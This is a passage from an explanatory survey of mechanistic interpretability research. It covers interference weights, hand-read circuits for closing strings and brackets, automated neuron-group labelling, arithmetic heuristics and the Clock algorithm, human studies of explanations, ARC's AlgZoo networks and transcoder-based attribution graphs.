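Lee and colleagues tested this on a single attention head trained to find an item by two hidden properties. Swapping two items' keys along the recovered directions for both properties moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less. The method recovered the number of dimensions for each property only when the head had enough room for both. Otherwise the head stored them in superposition. They also found readable directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, including some for the category of an item in a list. They can calculate how much of an attention score these directions leave unexplained, which is useful because a researcher could easily overlook an important feature. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in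 Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) also look for a small number of directions behind each attention pattern, and require a provable causal link between the two.

### Large edges that do nothing useful

An edge can also be misleading even when the nodes at both ends are easy to understand. If an earlier feature writes along the direction $\mathbf{v}$ and a later feature reads along the direction $\mathbf{u}$, the direct connection between them has strength $\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}$. Researchers call this a virtual weight because it is computed by multiplying the model's weights and isn't itself one of them.

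With superposition, unrelated features can have large virtual weights by chance. Two random directions of length 1 in a 256-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.06 in magnitude. Among 4,096 random directions, the one that best matches a given direction will have a dot product with it of about 0.2. The size of such a weight doesn't show that it arose by chance.

An interference weight is a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid such weights. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one language-model feature's intended connections overlapped in size with its interference weights, so a size threshold could not separate them.

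Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model was kept simple, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were 331 million of these weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

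They measured two things about each weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is roughly how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that affects the score of one output token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

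where $s$ is the activity at the start of the edge and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the token it promotes is never plausible when the edge is active.

One such weight appears when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The last token before the final "E" is "IN", and the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, the one promoting "E", the correct continuation, came second. The misleading weight connects two ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain it.

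Some large weights are useful. A feature for Chinese text, as one would expect, has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But a reader who started with the largest edges could badly misunderstand another feature, which is active mainly on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, but these reach the feature by two paths, one direct and one through attention, that nearly cancel. The direct input from the line-break token is only weakly positive. A reader has to consider the paths together to see that the feature gets its main signal from attention to earlier code, and that negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it inactive on them.

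Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. The loss, initially 3.38, rose by about 0.01 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.07 with 85% removed. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the ranking were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse model. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. Both are more weights than the original model has. They suspect that the problem is the choice of nodes, and that grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might give a sparser graph.

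These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, so they miss interactions between weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses this in the earlier toy model by learning a ranking of the weights, keeping only the top ones and measuring the remaining network's loss. This method handled interference better than the others tested.

Interference can also affect circuits found by pruning nodes, since that method keeps every edge between the surviving nodes. Removing edges one at a time would reveal some of this interference, but on a narrow task it could also remove connections that matter for other tasks.

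### When the strength of a feature matters

In the six-edge circuit, the label "at least one input is on" perfectly predicts when $h_1$ is active, but not its value. When both inputs are on, $h_1$ is 2, and the right answer depends on that value. Someone who assumed $h_1$ was 1 whenever it was active would calculate $y = 1 - 2 = -1$, which is wrong. A complete description of $h_1$ would be "the number of inputs that are on".

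Gao and colleagues found features like this in their sparse models. In the circuit that determines how many brackets to close, one node has one activation level outside any list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. The activation of other nodes, especially in the keys of attention heads, grows steadily through the text, which lets a head attend more to recent tokens. Gao and colleagues consider such nodes understandable, but an explanation has to cover how active they are as well as when they are active.

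To find out how often strength matters, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, whichever was closer to the value it would otherwise have had. If a node's two values were 0 and 2, for example, an activity of 1.3 would become 2.

They introduced this step gradually during a further round of training and then measured the task loss. If the loss stays low, an on/off description of the nodes may be enough. This worked for many tasks but not all.

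The results were noisy, but they suggest a drawback of sparse training. With the total number of parameters fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but these generally did worse when every node was limited to two values. One possible reason is that a model with few connections has to send more information through each of them. The reader of a smaller circuit may then have fewer edges to check but need to know more about what each node's value means.

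## Stating the algorithm and testing whether a reader has understood it

A reader who understands a circuit can state the procedure it carries out, predict what the model will do on new inputs, and say where the model will fail. Predicting failures is the hardest of these to do without understanding the circuit. A model trained on Python usually closes a nested list correctly, so anyone who knows Python can predict most of its answers without looking at a circuit. Only someone who knows how the model counts brackets has a reason to expect a wrong answer on a particular list. The Alignment Research Center has a stricter standard, but researchers have tested few circuits even against this weaker one.

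### Three circuits read by hand

Gao and colleagues tried to state the full procedure for the three circuits they read by hand. They also removed leftover nodes and checked their descriptions by changing the nodes' values.

In the first task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP computes two signals at each token. A detector is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A classifier is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
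2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Suppose the query times the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of $e^6/(e^6+9)$, or about 0.98. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is about +0.98 or −0.98, which is enough to choose between the two marks.

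Gao and colleagues checked that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number on all kinds of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Calling the query constant is therefore a good approximation, though not exact.

A reader who knows this procedure can invent a hard case, such as code with a finished string in single quotation marks followed by an unfinished one in double marks. If the detector is equally active on both opening marks, the head will attend to them equally, and the +1 and −1 will cancel. The circuit would favor neither closing mark. The full model may have another way to handle such code, so testing the model on it would show how far the explanation extends beyond the original task.

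In the second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit has three steps. First, each opening bracket activates a detector. Next, an attention head with a nearly zero query attends to all tokens about equally, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

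Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $b_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, leaving out a constant factor. Finally, a second head uses $d$ as its query and has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the scores of the real tokens. The sink takes nearly all the attention when $d$ is small, so the head does little. If $d$ is large enough, the head attends to real tokens and makes two closing brackets more likely.

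Gao and colleagues call $d$ the nesting depth. "Density of opening brackets" would be more accurate, because $d$ depends on the length of the text and, as they describe it, doesn't fall when a bracket closes. The two quantities are correlated on short, simple lists, so either label would fit the data there.

The algorithm is this simple partly because Gao and colleagues simplified the pruned circuit themselves. In that circuit, another attention layer amplified $d$, and a late MLP helped turn the result into output scores. They removed both and scaled up two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested whether the removed parts did anything else. Removing the amplification from the full model raised the loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a multiple of the earlier signal raised it by only 0.0007. The removed parts therefore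 seem mostly redundant, and leaving them out makes the algorithm much easier to state. A pruning program that can only keep or delete nodes could not have made this simplification.

The third task is to tell whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. The code should continue with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string. One head copies the name `current` to the token that shows the type, such as `set()`. When the variable appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the variable's new position.

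This description doesn't fully determine what happens if the code first makes `current` a set and then a string. Both type tokens would carry the name `current`, and the second head would need some way to attend more to the later one. A reader with only the two-step description can see that the case is difficult but can't predict the answer.

Gao and colleagues describe their confidence differently for each circuit and report how many edges connect its parts to the rest of the model.

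| Task | Parts in the explanation | Edges connecting them to the model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | "Confident" |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | "Reasonably confident" |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | They "believe" the account |

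The researchers knew which task they were explaining, so they could ignore the 32 edges that string closing doesn't use. The edge totals matter for someone exploring the model without a task in mind, who would have to start from a node and work out which of its edges belong together. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this would be possible with 41 edges, but think it would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit, which has 1,500. A circuit that is easy to follow once isolated can therefore still be hard to find or recognise inside the model.

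### Predicting failures on long lists

A model that follows the bracket procedure would fail in two ways that a reader might not expect from the task. Suppose, for illustration, that the model closes two brackets whenever the density is above 0.10.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Density | Predicted answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 15 | 0.07 | One | One |
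| Short nested list | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with three unclosed brackets | 4 | 25 | 0.16 | Two | One |

Both failures occurred. An adversarial comment containing unclosed brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. On long nested lists, the unpruned model wrongly predicted one bracket. The errors also tracked the activity of the node that carries $d$, as expected if dilution is the cause.

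Correctly predicting that the model will fail on long lists is much better evidence of understanding than correctly predicting more of its answers on ordinary lists. A circuit that tracked depth would give the same answers on short lists but wouldn't fail on long ones. The test also addresses some of the doubts about pruned circuits, because the full model fails too, not just the part the researchers isolated.

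Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that the failure isn't specific to sparse training. Reading a sparse model therefore led to a useful discovery about dense ones. The shared mistake is weaker evidence that dense models also average over brackets, since other ways of counting could become less reliable as the text gets longer. To test this, someone would have to locate an averaging step in a dense model and change its output.

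### Swapping values that should be equivalent

A stated algorithm can also fail a test that changes values inside the model instead of its input. Under causal scrubbing, which Gao and colleagues use as a reference point, exchanging two values of a node should not affect performance if the explanation gives them the same meaning. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value the node takes on ordinary text should be an acceptable replacement.

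For the string circuit, this would mean taking the classifier's value from one double quotation mark and using it at another. If only the type of mark matters, the model should still close the string correctly. If performance falls, the value must carry something else that the explanation omits.

Gao and colleagues write that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The first requirement holds for some tasks but not all. In early experiments, the second requirement was much harder to satisfy than the test they used, which sets irrelevant nodes to their average value. The three written procedures may still describe the main steps correctly, but they do not fully account for every value in the circuit.

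A common, easier test swaps node values between two prompts that differ only in the answer, but it can miss a whole step of an algorithm. In one version of the variable task, the prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the type. Swapping values within a pair never changes the name, so the nodes that copy the name appear to do nothing, and an explanation that omitted how the model finds the right variable would still score well. Gao and colleagues found that circuits scored well more easily on this test but were less satisfactory to read.

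### Describing groups of nodes automatically

A day of work per circuit is practical for three tasks but not for thousands. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated much of the reading. They began with circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found with the method from their earlier paper, and then:

1. Calculated a profile for each neuron, showing which input tokens contributed to its activity and which possible next words it made more or less likely.
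2. Grouped neurons with similar profiles.
3. Had a language model describe what activates each group and what the group does to the output.
4. Gave each description to another model or another run of the same model, which had to predict the group's profile from it.

Two neurons can respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. To keep such neurons apart, Arora and colleagues combine the similarity of their inputs, $a$, and of their outputs, $c$, using the harmonic mean:

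$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Negative similarities count as zero, so two neurons with opposed outputs have a combined similarity of zero.

A description's score is the correlation between the predicted profile and the real one, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. To compare automatic descriptions with human ones, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had already assembled for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An expert and a language model each described every group from the same examples.

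| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: language model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On average, the language model did about as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs. But the comparison favours the language model, because its score was the best of 20 attempts. A language model also made the predictions, so the scores measure how useful the descriptions are to a language model. An expert's label might rely on knowledge that a human reader would have but the predictor lacked.

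Each group also gets its score separately. Suppose a circuit has groups for Dallas, Texas and "capital", each perfectly described. The model might use Dallas to find Texas and then use Texas to find Austin, or the groups might independently make Austin more likely. The descriptions could be equally good in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could replace the Texas group's activity with activity representing California. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, its answer should change to Sacramento, even though the question still mentions Dallas.

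Arora and colleagues tested the effect of switching off each group. The full model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These effects fit the labels and support the two-step account, though most groups had little effect when switched off alone.

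A question about a city in Georgia was harder to explain. Switching off groups with labels about unrelated places, such as Florida, left "Georgia" at about 63% and the right answer, "Atlanta", at about 34%. The intact model therefore probably gets this question wrong. Many of the same groups were active for both questions, and their labels don't explain why the model would get Texas right and Georgia wrong, which an explanation of the whole procedure should do.

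Labels were even less reliable guides in an experiment by Arora and colleagues, who studied a prompt that sometimes makes the model give dangerous advice about taking pills. They switched off or doubled the activity of each of several groups and generated 50 answers each time. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Label of the group | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
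|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing "pills safety redirect" made harmful answers more common, as a reader would expect from removing a safety response. A reader would expect the same from removing "medication safety deflection", but harmful answers disappeared. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have reduced them, but they doubled. These groups may do several things, or their effects may depend on other groups. The labels are short summaries of longer descriptions, which might have led to better predictions. Still, someone who chose which group to switch off by its label could have made the model more dangerous.

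### Clear rules without a short procedure

A model may have no short procedure to find, even though most of its units are clear. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that this is the case for arithmetic in several language models. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in models including Llama 3 8B, where each number up to 1,000 is a single token. Attention heads brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP neurons in the later layers produced the answer.

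About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of the model's performance. Many had patterns that people could recognise. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, when the result had a certain remainder, or when both numbers were the same. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

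The rules can narrow down the answer together, though no single rule gives it. Suppose three neurons respond to 226 − 68. The first adds one point to every result from 150 to 180, the second adds one to every result from 140 to 160, and the third adds one to every result ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three points, while 148, 155 and 168 each get two.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A match required an overlap of more than 0.6 between the prompts that activated the neuron most and those to which the rule should apply, so some descriptions were only approximate. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other prompts. Some accuracy remained because other rules still supported the right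 answer and the neurons for a rule didn't respond to every case it should cover.

This mechanism can be stated in one sentence: each neuron supports some answers, and the network gives the answer with the most support. But that sentence leaves out which answers each neuron supports and how strongly. Unlike in the graph of cities and countries, no single rule covers all the connections, so a reader needs the details of thousands of neurons to predict a particular answer.

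This becomes a problem when the reader tries to predict the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues first suspected that the model failed when too few rules applied to a prompt. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower. Counting the rules that apply would therefore mislead a reader, who would have to add up the neurons' strengths instead.

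Later work found more structure than a bag of separate rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

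There is one line, and one circle for each value of $T$. On the circle with $T=10$, each step of 1 is a tenth of a turn, so the position gives the last digit. To add 7 and 5 on this circle, we start at 252 degrees, the position of 7, and turn by another 180. The total, 432 degrees, is a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2. On the circle with $T=100$, the sum is at 43.2 degrees, the position of 12. A person can state and use this method, called the Clock algorithm, without a list of neurons.

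In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in the middle layers build a representation of their sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's internal values with ones calculated from the circles and the line. At some layers, their nine-parameter formula for the sum worked better than a 27-dimensional general-purpose summary of the activations. Similar formulas fitted to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons gave about 75% of the performance of the actual inputs.

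But Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know exactly how the MLPs combine the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

but they could not isolate this calculation. This is a significant gap, because combining the two numbers is the step that does the addition. The formula for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

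The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a circle with $T=10$ could appear to follow a rule for results with a certain last digit, and one that responds to $T=2$ could appear to follow a rule for even numbers. The Clock may describe what many of the heuristic neurons have in common. If so, the reader needs fewer separate facts, although the number of neurons and edges stays the same. But the Clock would add every pair of numbers correctly, and GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right. To predict GPT-J's mistakes, a reader would still need to know how the neurons depart from the Clock.

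*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the heuristics also work when the same problem appears as a word problem or Python code instead of an equation. In three Llama models, a small set of neurons mattered in all three formats and tended to follow the same types of rule in each one. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and was lower when the comparison included less important ones. A reader who learned the rules from equations could therefore reuse much of that knowledge on word problems.

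When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most errors, and more than 97% for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. But the copied activations came from a problem with the same numbers, so they may already have carried most of the answer. The result shows that later layers can use those activations in either format, but a reader can't learn from it which word problems will fail or why the neurons had the wrong values.

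### What human readers gain from a smaller explanation

The people who read the circuits in these papers were mostly the researchers who found them. Testing whether a small explanation helps anyone else requires giving it to other people and measuring what they can do with it.

The best evidence comes from models simpler than neural networks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw how it calculated the price or saw only its prediction. The models were otherwise equivalent, so differences in accuracy could not explain the results.

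People were better at predicting the model's output when they could see the calculation and had only two inputs to consider. A smaller model therefore did help with a task close to the standard for an intelligible algorithm, but it didn't make people more likely to follow its output when doing so would have helped them. Reproducing a model's answer is evidently a different skill from recognising a bad one, since people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. They apparently had too much information to attend to.

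In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of sets of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to predict an answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would affect the answer. More complex rules generally took longer to use, and introducing new concepts affected performance more than repeating variables did.

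If this also holds for circuits, the number of new concepts may matter more to a reader than the number of edges. Naming a group of nodes makes the graph smaller but adds a concept for the reader to learn, so grouping could help or hurt.

Studies of circuit displays are much smaller. For *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built a website that shows several analyses of a 7-billion-parameter language model, with explanations written by another AI model. One page shows a circuit as a graph of labelled features and lets users explore a small part of it at a time. Eighteen computer science students spent about an hour with the website, rated it, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages.

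The average comprehension score was 0.95 for novices, 0.98 for students with intermediate experience, and 1.00 for experts. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that the explanations helped novices catch up. But almost all the answers were correct, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The estimated correlation was 0.30, and a real correlation of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a study of 18 people. The study also had no comparison group without the AI-written explanations, and students could have found answers in that text without understanding the graph.

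In interviews, students found the main circuit graph overwhelming and described the view of a smaller subnetwork as "very clear". This direct comparison favors the smaller display, but only on how clear it seemed. The comprehension scores cover whole pages, so they can't show whether students learned more from the smaller view or missed something that only the full graph contained.

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) asked 33 people about circuits from image classifiers. Their method produces several small circuits for an image instead of one large one, and each small circuit is meant to represent a concept such as "flags" or "sky". Participants saw each neuron illustrated with parts of images that activated it. They gave the circuits an average of 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and 4.45 for representing what several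 images had in common. More than 90% thought the connections were appropriate, and 70% preferred the circuits to those from an earlier method.

These ratings suggest that the circuits look reasonable to people, but the study didn't measure whether people understood them. The high rating for connections also partly results from how the method chooses them. It connects two neurons only if silencing the first affects the second and the two share enough of their most activating images. It therefore leaves out most connections between neurons with unrelated images, even if the network relies on them. People are likely to approve of the remaining connections because they link neurons that respond to similar images.

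An example from Kwon and colleagues could serve as a comprehension test. A classifier mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. The score for the correct breed rose when they silenced a circuit that responded to soccer ball features, and rose again when they amplified a circuit for features of the dog. A study could show participants several circuits and ask them to predict these effects before seeing the results. Participants who liked the display but misunderstood it would then predict the effects incorrectly.

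The bracket circuit would allow a similar test for language models. One group of programmers could see the seven-node explanation, another the full pruned circuit, and a third only examples of the model's answers. All three would then predict what the model does with short lists, long lists and misleading comments. The third group is essential, because good programmers can guess most of the answers from the task alone. If the first group does better than the third on the lists that the model gets wrong, its members have learned something about the model from the small explanation.

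## Choosing between a smaller graph and a clearer one

When a graph can't be both small and clear, a reader has to decide which matters more. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released as test cases for interpretability, includes two that illustrate this choice. Each finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. One is small and was produced by training, while the other is larger and was designed by people.

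### Sixteen trained neurons and 22 designed ones

The networks read one number at a time. After each number $x_t$ they update their hidden neurons, whose values form the vector $h_t$. After the last number they calculate a score for every position and choose the highest:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

With $d$ hidden neurons and $n$ numbers, $W^{hi}$ has $d$ entries, $W^{hh}$ has $d^2$ and $W^{oh}$ has $nd$.

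| | Trained | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons ($d$) | 16 | 22 |
| Weights from the new number | 16 | 22 |
| Weights between hidden neurons | 256 | 484 |
| Weights to the ten scores | 160 | 220 |
| Total, including zeros | 432 | 726 |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 99% |

ARC's researchers arrived at the larger network by generalising from five neurons in the trained one. After they rescaled the neurons, the weights that mattered were close to 1 or −1. Write $x$ for the new number and $n_2$ for the value of neuron 2, and so on, with the old values on the right of each arrow. The five neurons then approximately follow these rules:

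$$\begin{aligned}
n_2 &\leftarrow n_2+n_4\\
n_4 &\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4)\\
n_7 &\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x)\\
n_6 &\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-x)\\
n_1 &\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x)
\end{aligned}$$

On a shorter list, 3, 8, 5, 1, they take these values:

| Number read | $n_2$ | $n_4$ | $n_7$ | $n_6$ | $n_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 8, so 0 |
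| 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the newest one, and neuron 4 holds how much the newest one exceeds it, so their sum is the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 1 both subtract the newest number, which is 1 at the end of the list, so we add 1 back to each and get 8 and 5. The 8 is the largest number in the list if you leave out the 5, and the 5 is the largest if you leave out the 8.

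ARC calls this kind of value a leave-one-out maximum. It equals the largest number in the list unless that number is the one left out, in which case it equals the second-largest. The handcrafted network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, but it needs more information because they don't determine where the second-largest number is. For example, the lists 5, 8, 3, 1 and 3, 8, 5, 1 have the same leave-one-out maxima in the same order, but their second-largest numbers are in different places.

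ARC couldn't extend this account to the rest of the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC did not find counterparts in the handcrafted network for most of the trained neurons. The errors from treating weights as exactly 1 or −1 also grow as the neurons get more complex.

### What ARC would count as an explanation

ARC asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy that comes from reasoning about its weights instead of running it on examples. For practical purposes, the estimate should be at least as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. Running the trained network on 1,000 random lists takes about 2.9 million multiplications, and the typical error of the resulting estimate is

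$$\sqrt{\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{1000}} \approx 0.0067$$

or 0.67 percentage points. A method that reasons from the weights would have to do as well for the same cost, on average over similar networks. ARC writes that this would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one.

ARC's test for full understanding, called surprise accounting, is harder to pass. Each check of the weights that could have turned out differently adds bits to a total, which should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. ARC thinks it passed this test with a network of two neurons and ten weights that finds the smaller of two numbers. Checking the signs and sizes of weights added 14 bits, comparing four pairs of coefficients added 4, and confirming that two other pairs were equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 added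 22, for a total of 40.

That explanation works by examining every region of inputs in which the network is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the method soon becomes impractical. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

Readers who worked on the problem have described more of the 432-weight network. One closely fitted four of its neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden neurons together trace a spiral whose angle gives a number's position, and that removing almost any neuron badly damages accuracy. The spiral suggests that the network may be easier to understand through directions shared by many neurons than one neuron at a time. ARC's standard would also require deriving such patterns from the weights.

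The comparison shows that a network with more neurons can be easier to explain than one with fewer, but it doesn't show that clarity always needs a larger graph. The total of 726 includes weights that are zero. In the rules above, neuron 7 uses only three of its 17 possible inputs. If most neurons in the handcrafted network are like this, that network may have fewer nonzero weights than the trained one, and so more nodes but fewer edges.

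The case also has little bearing on pruning, because ARC designed the network to be small and nobody removed parts of it to get a circuit. ARC's standard is far stricter than those in most circuit papers. Someone who can't estimate the network's accuracy to within a percentage point may still know what neuron 6 does.

The clearer network does the same task as the trained one, but it doesn't explain the trained one, because most of their neurons don't correspond. Anyone who uses a clear network to explain a confusing one has to show that the two work in the same way.

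### More units, and a stand-in for the model

Researchers can't design a clear language model by hand, but they can train a clearer substitute for parts of an existing one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces a model's MLPs with a much larger set of features. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. If $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activities at layer $\ell'$, the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

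$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'} + \mathbf{e}^{\ell}$$

where the matrices $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ turn features into MLP outputs and $\mathbf{e}^{\ell}$ is whatever the features get wrong. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

Without the error terms, the substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. The test included only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so it left out the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers add the error terms back and hold attention and normalisation constant. The substitute then matches the original exactly on that prompt, though it may reach the answer in a different way.

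The resulting attribution graphs can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Judged by size, the pruned graphs are much worse than the nine-edge circuit for closing a string.

People can read sparse subgraphs because the nodes have labels and similar nodes can share one. Ameisen and colleagues gave a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers put all three in one box. Their final diagram has boxes for the words, for producing each initial in the right place, and for producing "DAG".

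The researchers made the diagram small again by merging nodes as well as deleting them. Readers can still inspect the parts of the graph inside a merged box, but not the deleted nodes. Merging is also risky, because the researchers decide which differences between features don't matter. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could make all the groups they needed, and they generally trusted human labels more than automatic ones. ADAG later automated much of this work, with mixed results.

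### What the clearer units buy

Clear units let researchers test intermediate steps, such as whether a model identifies Texas before naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute model with 30 million features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

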